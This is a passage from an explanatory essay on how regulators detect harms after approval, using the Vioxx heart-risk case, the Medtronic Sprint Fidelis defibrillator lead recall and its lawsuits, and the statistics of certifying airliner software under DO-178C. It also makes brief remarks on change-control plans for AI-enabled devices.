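The largest estimate of the harm multiplies APPROVe's result by the number of users. Topol reported that 3.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 1.9% on placebo had a heart attack or stroke, a difference of 16 per 1,000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) applies that difference to 80 million users and gets a potential 1.3 million extra events worldwide. This figure is probably far too high, because it assumes that the average user took the drug for 2.4 years, as patients in APPROVe did. Many people take a painkiller for a few weeks, and in the British records that Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied, about half of the comparison patients had gone more than six months without a prescription.

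*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010) gives a smaller estimate for the United States alone, which it attributes to Graham and colleagues: up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, including 40,000 to 60,000 deaths. Such estimates combine the ordinary rate of heart disease, the amount of the drug that people took and its relative risk, and they depend heavily on the relative risk. Graham's team also compared 8,134 American patients with 31,496 controls. *Risk of Bias in Systematic Reviews of Non-Randomized Studies* lists the result as a 34% increase in the odds of heart disease on rofecoxib, with a confidence interval that just includes no increase. Using 34% instead of APPROVe's 92% would reduce a national estimate to little more than a third of its size.

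A third approach needs no assumption about relative risk. *The Tell-Tale Heart* compared hospital stays for heart attacks with national prescriptions over several years. The stays rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on the market and closely followed prescriptions for rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not. But other changes in those years, such as more sensitive blood tests for heart attacks, could have contributed to the rise, and the method can't separate the effects of the two drugs.

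### Why doctors' reports missed it

Suppose a doctor has 50 patients taking rofecoxib all year, with the same risks as the people in APPROVe. About two of them would have a heart attack, stroke or similar event every five years without the drug, and nearly four would with it. The doctor would see one extra case about every three years, with nothing to distinguish it from the others. Arthritis also raises the risk of heart disease, so the doctor could easily attribute the extra case to the patient's arthritis.

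Even doctors who suspect a drug may not report it. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that spontaneous reporting, the kind of passive system that received the RotaShield reports, misses more than 90% of serious reactions.

In a retrospective analysis of the World Health Organization's reporting database, Patadia and colleagues found that reports of heart attacks on Vioxx did not cross the usual threshold for a warning signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. The database eventually received 2,422 reports, 93% of them about heart attacks from before the withdrawal. Publicity, and possibly lawyers looking for clients, had prompted people to report old cases. The study may exaggerate the delay, since its listed search terms include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", the medical name for a heart attack. According to Coca and colleagues,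 FDA had already prepared two reports on possible cardiovascular reactions to Vioxx by February 2001.

Spontaneous reports have still led to many withdrawals. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that individual case reports were the best available evidence for 71% of the withdrawals. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal. However, a list of withdrawn drugs tends to leave out drugs whose harms nobody noticed, so it can't show how many harms the reports miss.

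### What routine health records could have shown

Doctors and hospitals record heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug, so researchers can compare the rates in people who take it and people who do not. Patadia and colleagues did this with seven European databases covering 30 million people, and found a strong signal linking Vioxx to heart attacks in the third quarter of 2000. Their method did not correct for differences between the two groups, such as arthritis. The apparent relative risk also fell from above 4 in 2000 to about 2 later, possibly because the first people to receive the drug were sicker. Even so, monitoring on this scale would have given regulators a reason to investigate four years before the withdrawal, or perhaps three, allowing for delays in getting the data.

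Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied the same question in British general practice records, using two methods. The first compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had none of these. Current use was associated with an 18% higher risk than past use, and the increase became statistically significant once three years of data were available.

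The second method compared each patient with the same patient at earlier times. This removes the effect of anything about the patient that stays the same, such as sex or a long-standing illness. In the three months before the event, 42% of patients had a rofecoxib prescription, compared with 29% in earlier three-month periods. The method estimated an 83% increase in risk overall and found a significant signal after two years, in 2001.

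The earlier signal may be partly due to rofecoxib's growing use. When a drug is becoming more popular, patients are more likely to have taken it recently than earlier, even if it does no harm. Rofecoxib was new in 1999, so this bias would have been strongest in the years that produced the signal. But Moslemzadeh and colleagues also describe a Danish study that corrected for such trends using people without heart attacks, and it would have detected the risk after a year and a half.

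These researchers knew which drug and which harm to examine, whereas a regulator that screened every drug for every illness would get many false alarms. But by 2001 VIGOR's results had suggested that Vioxx might cause heart attacks, so a search of health records could have started with one drug and one harm, as REST did for rotavirus vaccine.

### What the lawsuits added

Patients and their families filed more than 27,000 lawsuits over Vioxx, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues, 2022). In November 2007 Merck agreed to settle them for $4.85 billion, without admitting fault. That was about $180,000 per lawsuit, or a little under two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 level of $2.5 billion a year.

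The lawsuits also produced documents that the public would probably not have seen otherwise. Lawyers subpoenaed a memorandum dated 5 July 2000, which indicated that at least two of VIGOR's authors knew about the three missing heart attacks more than four months before the article appeared. The journal's editors also found from a computer disk that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

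The FDA had already made the three heart attacks public in 2001. The editors had seen the FDA's disclosure but assumed the heart attacks had happened too late for the authors to include. People therefore learned more from the memorandum about the authors' conduct than about the drug. The editors also learned of the memorandum more than a year after the withdrawal, too late to protect anyone taking Vioxx.

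McHenry describes a similar discovery about Advantage, another Merck trial, whose published results omitted some participants' deaths. The trial article's first author said Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and had written the first draft. Documents from lawsuits over the antidepressant paroxetine showed that its maker had presented a failed trial in adolescents as a success. Such discoveries depend on what courts release, and McHenry says trade-secret law keeps most of the documents from the public.

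### How often regulators find new risks

FDA often learns of serious risks after approval. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) describes a study of all 222 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and 59 public safety alerts. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Most of the main trials behind such approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist.

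*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined cancer drugs that FDA approved on early signs of benefit. It found that 36 of the 52 approved from 2011 to 2020, or 69%, later had a safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. That share is higher than in the earlier study, but it includes ordinary additions to a label's warnings, which the earlier study did not count. Boxed warnings, public alerts and withdrawals alone affected at most 12 drugs, or 23%. The cancer drugs also had less time for problems to appear, so the two studies can't show which group was riskier.

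FDA usually responds to uncertainty at approval by asking for more research afterwards. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that FDA required at least one follow-up study for 97 of 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012. For another 5, FDA required no studies, but the companies promised some.

These figures can be read as evidence that surveillance works, since regulators found new risks and usually dealt with them by changing the label, and only 3 of the 222 drugs had to leave the market. They can also be read as evidence that approval depends heavily on surveillance, because FDA had allowed almost a third of the drugs into use before it knew about a risk that later called for a prominent warning or an alert. Nicholas Downing, who led the study, said in Pharmacy Times' *Drug safety concerns often noted after receiving FDA approval* that the findings showed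 FDA taking its responsibility seriously, but also that many patients take a drug before its risks become clear.

Both readings can be true, but the evidence for the second is stronger. A count of safety events includes only the harms that someone found. Mooghali and colleagues found safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required confirmatory studies included a safety analysis, compared with 24 of the other 39. FDA may have asked for safety analyses of the drugs that worried it most, but closer study may also uncover more harm. If it does, some drugs without a recorded event have risks that nobody has looked for properly.

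Harm can also continue after a safety event is recorded. By the standards of these studies, Vioxx counted as caught by April 2002, when its label changed, but in the European databases that Patadia and colleagues studied, use of the drug kept growing until early 2004. Withdrawal was much more effective, and those databases recorded no new heart attacks during use of the drug from the start of 2005. Among withdrawn drugs that had gone on sale after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of ten years between launch and the first withdrawal in any country, including three years after the first published report of the adverse reaction that led to it.

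If the FDA had been unable to change its decision after 1999, it would have needed a trial like APPROVe before approving Vioxx. Such a trial was feasible, because researchers had a biological reason to suspect that the drug could harm the heart, and they could count heart attacks. But a larger trial of one suspected harm would not have replaced the years of surveillance that the FDA relies on to find other harms.

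## A defibrillator lead: when a recalled device stays in the patient

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, patients stopped taking it, but an implant stays in the body after its maker stops selling it. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead was a thin wire that joined an implanted defibrillator to the heart. About 268,000 patients had one when Medtronic recalled it in October 2007 because it was prone to break. Medtronic advised doctors to leave nearly all of the leads in place.

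A defibrillator monitors the heart through the lead and, if it detects a dangerously fast rhythm, sends a shock down the same lead. About 10% of the confirmed fractures were in the conductors that carry the shock, so the defibrillator might fail to deliver one when it was needed. The other 90% were in the conductors that sense and pace the heart. A fracture there can produce electrical noise that the defibrillator misreads as a dangerously fast rhythm, and it then shocks a fully conscious patient. The Star Tribune reported that one patient received 54 such shocks.

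### Approval as a change to an earlier lead

FDA's strictest route for devices is premarket approval. The maker submits full reports of its studies, and FDA must find a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court put the average review at 1,200 hours. The maker files a supplement for any change to an approved device that affects its safety or effectiveness. FDA judges the supplement by largely the same criteria, but the maker can rely on evidence about the earlier version.

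FDA approved the Sprint Fidelis through the latest in a line of such supplements. According to *In re Medtronic* (2010), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, FDA approved Medtronic's Transvene lead system in December 1993, then a series of progressively smaller leads including the Sprint Quattro, and the Fidelis in June 2004. FDA's *PMA Final Decisions Rendered for June 2004* (2004) describes the change in one line as the addition of a polyurethane overlay. FDA approved 49 supplements and 4 original applications that month. The Fidelis was only 2.2 millimetres thick. Manufacturers wanted thinner leads because they are easier to implant and less likely to block a vein or make a heart valve leak, according to *Rationale and design of the Lead Evaluation for Defibrillation and Reliability study*.

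Maisel (2009) reports in *Protecting Patients from Defective Medical Devices* that FDA approved the lead without any human clinical data. Maisel, a cardiologist who had chaired two of FDA's advisory panels, was urging the Senate to make it easier to sue device makers. But the cardiology magazine DAIC (2014) reported the same about the Fidelis and another recalled lead, St. Jude Medical's Riata. Because both were design changes to earlier products, their makers did not have to test them in patients first.

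A short trial would probably have missed the fault anyway. About 1.4% of Fidelis leads failed in their first year, compared with an accepted rate of about 0.5% a year for defibrillator leads. In a one-year trial of 300 patients, about four leads would have failed, where one or two failures were normal. By the formula used earlier for rotavirus vaccines, detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,800 patients in each group. After five years the gap was much wider, and about 130 patients in each group would have been enough, but FDA would have had to hold back the new lead until 2009 or later. Few device makers would accept a five-year wait for every design change, and patients would lose real improvements.

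### How the fractures came to light

Medtronic began selling the lead in the United States in September 2004 and, by Maisel's account, received reports of fractures within months. Public Citizen's *Letter Urging an Investigation of Medtronic Defibrillator Recall* counted 152 injury reports in the first two months of 2007, up from 27 in the same months of 2006. The consumer group acknowledged that some of this increase was expected because leads are more likely to break the longer they have been implanted. Without knowing how many leads were in use, and for how long, nobody could calculate a failure rate from the reports.

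Doctors at one hospital could detect the problem. Robert Hauser and his colleagues at the Minneapolis Heart Institute had implanted 583 Fidelis leads and 285 of the older Quattro leads. Fidelis leads failed in six patients between 4 and 23 months after surgery, and five of those patients received multiple needless shocks. *Early failure of a small-diameter high-voltage implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead* reported that the Fidelis leads were significantly less durable than the Quattros. Six cases were enough because a broken wire is distinctive, unlike a heart attack in a patient on Vioxx, and because the doctors had their own comparison group.

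Medtronic's response is partly in dispute. Patients who later sued alleged that the company told doctors poor surgical technique might be causing the failures, and that it kept selling its existing stock after FDA approved a modified version in July 2007. According to Beudamed's *P920015 S037*, a copy of an FDA record, the modification strengthened one leg of the connector. At most a tenth of the confirmed fractures occurred there, so the change would not have solved the main problem.

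By October 2007 Medtronic had three sources of data, set out in its recall letter to doctors, *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007). Returned leads suggested that 99.2% were still working after 30 months, an overestimate because hospitals do not return every failed lead. A long-running study and a network that monitors patients' devices remotely both gave 97.7%, compared with 99.1% for the Quattro. The difference was not yet statistically significant, although Medtronic expected it to become so. Medtronic therefore acted before its own data were conclusive, but three years after the first sales and several months after Hauser's team had raised the alarm.

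Manufacturers do not always make such problems public. Another company's defibrillator lead, the Biotronik Linox, also failed unusually often. *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate of a widely used implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* reports that the problem became known only through several small registries independent of the company.

### What the recall could do

Medtronic stopped distributing the lead on 15 October 2007, told doctors not to implant any more and asked for unused leads back. This protected patients who had not yet received the lead. For those who already had it, the FDA explained that recalling an implant does not always mean removing it.

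Those patients got warnings and new settings. Doctors could program the defibrillator to wait for a longer run of fast beats before giving a shock, so that a brief burst of noise was less likely to trigger one. They could also turn on an alarm that monitored the lead's electrical impedance, which rises when a conductor cracks. Medtronic (2008) estimated that, even with these measures, only 49% of patients with a fracture would get more than two days' notice before a needless shock.

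Medtronic could not repair the wire, but it then wrote better detection software that doctors could load into about 93% of its implanted defibrillators without surgery. The company expected the software to give 76% of patients with fractures three days' notice, according to its *Sprint Fidelis® Model 6949 Lead Performance* (2009). *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* (Bracke and van Gelder, 2015) reports one study of such alerts in which the average burst of needless shocks fell from 13 to 3.

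### Why most patients kept the lead

The leads kept failing for years. Medtronic's *6949 Sprint Fidelis* reports results up to November 2024 for 986 leads of the most common model.

| Years since implant | Share of leads that had failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 11.8% |
| 10 | 23.4% |
| 15 | 36.5% |

The later figures are uncertain because Medtronic was still following only 55 leads at 15 years. Other groups of patients had five-year failure rates of 9.1% and 16.8%.

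Removing a lead can itself harm the patient, because scar tissue grows around the lead and can make it hard to pull out. Medtronic's recall letter cited studies in which between 1.4% and 7.3% of extractions led to death or further surgery, and a later series of Fidelis extractions had major complications in 8.1% of patients. Most patients would also need a new lead, which carries risks of its own.

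A failed lead, on the other hand, rarely kills. For a patient to die because a shock did not come, the lead has to fail and the heart has to need a shock before anyone notices. Bracke and van Gelder assumed that 3% of leads fail each year, and estimated from trials that a working defibrillator saves 2% to 3% of patients a year. If every failure went unnoticed for a full year, the yearly risk of death would be about

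0.03 × 0.025 = 0.00075

or 1 in 1,300. Bracke and van Gelder, who also allowed for doctors replacing failed leads, put the risk below 0.1% a year.

That is far below the complication rate for surgery, but most complications are not fatal, and a yearly risk adds up. In one series of 308 Fidelis extractions, one patient died. At 1 in 1,300 a year, the risk of keeping the lead would match that of extraction after about four years. If alarms and check-ups caught the average failure within a month, the risk would fall to about 1 in 16,000 a year and take about fifty years to match. This rough calculation leaves out any deaths from needless shocks, but it suggests that leaving the leads in place was good advice mainly because doctors could monitor them.

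The recorded deaths are consistent with that advice. By March 2009, Medtronic's panel of outside doctors had identified 13 deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor, and four of them were associated with removing the lead. The panel could not establish causes with certainty, and deaths may have gone unrecognised because doctors rarely check a defibrillator's records after a patient dies. However, Bracke and van Gelder found only one study comparing patients with Fidelis and Quattro leads, and it showed no difference in survival. They also describe the earlier recall of the Telectronics Accufix pacemaker lead, in which the response caused more fatal complications than the defect did.

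The balance changes when a defibrillator's battery runs down, because a surgeon has to operate anyway. Bracke and van Gelder favoured adding a new lead then, but advised against extracting the old one unless it was infected or causing trouble, so a patient with a replacement might still carry the recalled lead for life.

FDA closed the recall in June 2011, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Medtronic Sprint Fidelis Lead* (2007). Eight months earlier, Medtronic had estimated that 170,000 of the leads were still in patients. For the most common model, Medtronic estimated in November 2024 that about 24,000 of the 186,000 leads it had registered in the United States were still active.

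### Chains of similarity

Most new devices do not go through premarket approval. When Congress began regulating devices in 1976, it let products already on sale stay on the market until FDA called for their approval. To be fair to competitors, it also let a new device onto the market if FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to one exempt from premarket approval. This route is called 510(k) clearance, after the section of the law that describes it. In 2005 FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32. The Supreme Court has described 510(k) review as "focused on equivalence, not safety".

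Critics object that if nobody properly tested the first device in a long chain of comparisons, a hidden fault in it can pass to every later device that resembles it. Small differences can also compound. If reviewers cannot detect a 10% rise in the failure rate, ten successive devices could each fail 10% more often than the one before and still pass the comparison, and the last would fail 2.6 times as often as the original.

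FDA approved the Fidelis through supplements instead of 510(k) clearance, but the case still supports the second objection. The Fidelis apparently did not inherit its fault from the Quattro, which was much more reliable. FDA attributed the recall to the lead's design, and Medtronic had been making its leads smaller for a decade. A thicker lead's durability in a beating heart is weak evidence that a thinner one will last.

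Recall counts are a poor measure of which route is safer. Maisel reports that companies began 651 recalls in the 2006 fiscal year. Most would involve 510(k) devices even if the two routes were equally safe, because there are so many more 510(k) devices. Dividing by the number of devices would help, but the 510(k) group includes many simple products that could not do much harm if they failed. The Fidelis recall would also be counted under premarket approval, although nobody had tested the lead in people. It would be more informative to compare devices of similar risk by the evidence behind them, whatever their legal route.

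### Riegel and the Fidelis lawsuits

Patients who had a Fidelis lead sued Medtronic, as Vioxx users had sued Merck, but a Supreme Court decision four months after the recall greatly weakened their case. The decision concerned a different Medtronic product, a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during surgery. His doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure, and the label warned against using it in arteries like his. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, alleging that the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture were defective.

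The 1976 law forbids states to impose safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Court held that an award of damages counts as such a requirement when FDA has given the device premarket approval, so federal law bars the award. Lawyers call this pre-emption. The vote was 8 to 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. Justice Scalia reasoned that FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, whereas a jury sees the injured patient but not those the device helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had acted after a contraceptive implant, the Dalkon Shield, injured many women. She doubted that Congress meant to take away injured patients' right to compensation without saying so. She also quoted a former chief counsel of FDA, who had written that even the most thorough regulation may miss a problem.

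Scalia's argument is strongest when FDA has good evidence about the device. FDA had no results from patients for the Fidelis, yet the supplement gave Medtronic the same protection from lawsuits as a full application. Patients injured by a 510(k) device could still sue, because the Court had ruled in 1996 that a finding of equivalence imposes no specific safety requirement. Drug makers have no such protection written into the law either.

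In January 2009 federal judge Richard Kyle dismissed about 1,200 consolidated Fidelis cases, according to MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009). The Eighth Circuit upheld his decision in October 2010. It ruled that because FDA had approved the lead's warnings and design, a state could not demand stronger warnings or call the design defective. Patients also alleged that Medtronic had reported failures to FDA late, but the court held that only the federal government can enforce the reporting requirement.

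The patients could still win damages under state law, but only if Medtronic's conduct had also broken a federal requirement. They argued that the company had welded the leads badly. They lost because they could not name a specific requirement that the welding had broken, as those requirements were in approval files that only Medtronic and FDA could see. Judge Melloy, dissenting on this point, would have let the patients obtain some of the documents.

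The day before the ruling, Medtronic (2010) announced that it would pay $268 million to settle the suits, without admitting liability. Twin Cities Business' *Medtronic Pays $268M to Settle Faulty Device Suits* reported 8,100 plaintiffs, an average of about $33,000 each before legal fees. In 2007, before the Riegel decision, Medtronic had paid about $42,000 per lawsuit over another recalled defibrillator. The two amounts are hard to compare because one lawsuit can have several plaintiffs and the Fidelis suits included people whose leads still worked. Medtronic may have paid because it could not be sure of winning the appeals, or because Congress was considering the bill that Maisel supported. It paid even though pre-emption left patients with little power to force a trial or see the company's records.

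### Changes that FDA approves in advance

A maker must seek permission for each significant change, a rule that fits poorly with software it expects to retrain often. For devices that include AI, FDA now accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) describes the final guidance on these plans, which FDA issued in December 2024. FDA issued a newer version in August 2025.

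FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. The plans are available for both 510(k) devices and devices with premarket approval. For example, the maker of a program that detects abnormal heart rhythms might plan to retrain it every year on new recordings and release each version only if it missed no more cases than the previous one on a fixed set of test recordings. A limit measured against the original version would be safer, because a chain of comparisons can allow gradual decline.

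All of this depends on the maker controlling the updates. The maker retrains the program, runs the agreed tests and decides whether the new version reaches patients, and FDA can hold the maker to the plan. An AI developer that has published a model's weights could follow such a plan for its own later versions, but the plan would not bind anyone else who had a copy.

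## Airliner software: certifying failure rates too low to test

A regulator can ground a faulty airliner until its maker has fixed it, whereas a recalled heart lead usually stays in the patient. Civil aviation depends heavily on the power to ground aircraft, because nobody can test an airliner's software for long enough to show that it is safe. The usual target for each critical system is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years.

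The target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year, accumulates 10⁸ hours in 30 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that a system failing at the target rate has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in such a fleet. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) explains that because an airliner has many critical systems, perhaps 100, each has to meet 10⁻⁹ per hour for the whole aircraft to meet 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁷, the fleet would still have about ten catastrophic accidents in its lifetime.

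### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely it is to run for another t hours. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the answer is e^(−λt), but nobody knows λ. An observer with no prior opinion can treat every value of λ as equally likely at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging over it gives

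R(t | t₀) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t + t₀)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000. It has a 99% chance of lasting 10 more hours and a 0.1% chance of lasting a million. To be 90% sure that a system will run without failure for the fleet's 10⁸ hours, this observer would need 9 × 10⁸ hours of failure-free testing.

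An observer with some reason to trust the program can start from a more favourable belief. Littlewood and Strigini describe such beliefs with two numbers, a and b, which act roughly like a count of earlier failures and a number of earlier hours. The formula becomes

R(t | t₀) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

In the paper's example, the program needs an even chance of running for 10⁶ hours without failing, but engineers can test it for only 10³ hours. For an observer with a = 0.11 and b = 837, the test raises the estimated chance only from 46% to the required 50%. The test has a larger effect when starting beliefs are vaguer, and by the same formula an observer with b = 1 would move from 25% to 50%. But even that observer has to believe, before any testing, that the program has a one-in-four chance of running for more than a century without failing.

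*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reaches the same conclusion with conventional statistics. In its example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

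Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Testers find the common bugs first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new bug.

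### Why separately written versions fail together

Engineers make hardware more reliable by duplicating it. They can apply the same idea to software by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input a second, each version alone would fail about every 12 days, while the combined system would fail about once in 10⁸ hours.

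Using several versions of a program to achieve a very low failure rate depends on the versions failing independently, and experiments contradict that assumption. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million, but here they fail together on 1 in 10,000.

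At the failure rates that matter, testing cannot establish that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10⁴ hours and fail together once in 10⁵ hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

Having separately developed versions of a program vote on the output still improves reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites a reanalysis of Knight and Leveson's data in which three voting versions were five to nine times more reliable than one. The European Union's aviation agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) disagree about how much weight to give this. The European agency will not rely on careful development alone to prevent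 a total loss of flight controls, and has promoted separately developed software.

A different design does let engineers multiply two small probabilities. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, describe a full-featured program that runs beside a much simpler one, which performs only the critical tasks. The system fails only if both programs fail, and the second is so simple that it may have no faults. If the full program fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The bound holds for hard inputs too, because a program without faults handles them correctly, and the calculation already assumes that a faulty simple program fails whenever the full one does. The weak point is the 1%, which comes from expert judgement.

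British nuclear regulators have avoided requiring such low failure rates of software. In their guidelines in the early 1990s, they assumed that safety software could never fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The Sizewell B power station needed a shutdown system that failed at most once in 10 million demands. By Littlewood's account, the regulators accepted a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands for the software and relied on a separate hardwired system for the remaining factor of 10,000.

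### What DO-178C requires

Aviation certifiers ask makers how they wrote and checked their software, rather than asking them to measure its failure rate. The standard is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011. Its core differs little from that of the 1992 version, DO-178B.

Engineers first work out what would happen if the software failed, then assign the software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and Level D software 26. The maker writes down what the software must do, then traces each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. Reviewers can also trace from the code back to the requirements, to find code that no requirement calls for.

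The maker must also measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests run. At Level C, the tests have to run every statement. At Level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software allows reverse thrust only when both main wheels carry weight, three tests are enough: weight on both wheels, weight on only the left and weight on only the right. Someone other than the author has to check much of the work at Level A.

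None of this yields a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C's warning that meeting a software level does not imply a failure rate. The 10⁻⁹ target officially excludes software faults for the same reason.

The method also assumes that people wrote each line of the software to meet stated requirements. A language model's weights come from training, so nobody can trace a requirement to the weights that fulfil it. Even tests that exercised every weight would reveal little about how the model behaves on other inputs.

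### Process against record

Littlewood and Strigini complained that certifiers demanded a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, approved software on weaker grounds. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that it succeeds on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Even that estimate is optimistic, because success means meeting a failure-rate target like 10⁻⁹, and nobody had confirmed that most of the earlier projects met theirs.

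Defenders of the standard point to its results. Daniels and Tudor, who work in the industry, say that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service has been lost because DO-178B or DO-178C software failed to meet its requirements. The FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reported one passenger death in more than 90 million US airline flights over ten years. Daniels and Tudor also think the statistical models overstate software's reliability. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run without fault for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020.

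This record is good evidence that the process usually works, but weaker evidence about any one new program. If each of the world's 27,000 airliners flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet takes about 12 years to accumulate 10⁹ hours, and those hours are spread across many different programs. Littlewood found that losses early in the life of some aircraft types contributed disproportionately to accident rates.

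The record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw partly because its software would not deploy the ground spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear struts registered weight. Coverage tests would have confirmed that the software followed this rule. Daniels and Tudor accept the point and call requirements the weak link.

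Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their main conclusion but changed their emphasis. Finding bugs, or proving that code matches its specification, is evidence that the program may have no faults, rather than evidence that its failure rate is below some particular number above zero. They call the chance of having no faults the "probability of perfection". This probability is useful for aircraft because a perfect program never fails, however long the fleet flies. But they also found that the industry had collected little evidence of how well its recommended practices work, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

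By 2011 faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and some of the doubt shifted to whether the tests themselves could be trusted. Littlewood gives an example in which an observer suspects from the start that the program for checking results might be broken. More than 17,000 tests without a failure make that more likely, and the observer's confidence falls from 99.6% to 66.8%.

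### Gaining confidence by flying

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that a certifier initially needs only enough confidence to cover about six months of operation by a small fleet, not the whole life of the aircraft type. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

Probability of perfection makes this much safer than the earlier formula suggests. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and have no idea how often it would fail if it had one. Let y be the chance that a faulty program would have survived all the flights so far. If its failure rate is constant, the chance of a failure within the same number of flights again is

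0.1 × (y − y²) / (0.9 + 0.1y)

This is at most about 2.6%, whatever the value of y, compared with 50% for the observer who started with no opinion. A regulator could therefore let the fleet's total number of flights double at each stage and take a small risk each time, provided it could stop the flights after a failure. The 90% still has to come from evidence about how the engineers developed and checked the program.

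The remaining doubt accounts for nearly all of the risk in early flights. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine a certifier who is 99% sure that the chance of an accident is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight. If the certifier is wrong, the chance is at most 10⁻³. The most that the certifier can then claim about the next flight is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

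This figure is 10,000 times the official one, and tightening the official one to 10⁻¹² would hardly change it. Accident-free flights reduce this figure slowly. In another example, a certifier who is 80% sure of 10⁻⁵ needs about 1,000 accident-free flights to justify a figure of 10⁻⁴.

In a June 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) used more pessimistic numbers. If 90% of newly certified airliner types had an accident rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% had a rate of 10⁻², a passenger on a new type would face a risk of about 10⁻³ per flight. He recommended backup claims, which would still hold if the main one failed. If a backup claim limited the rate for that 10% to 10⁻⁴, the passenger's risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵.

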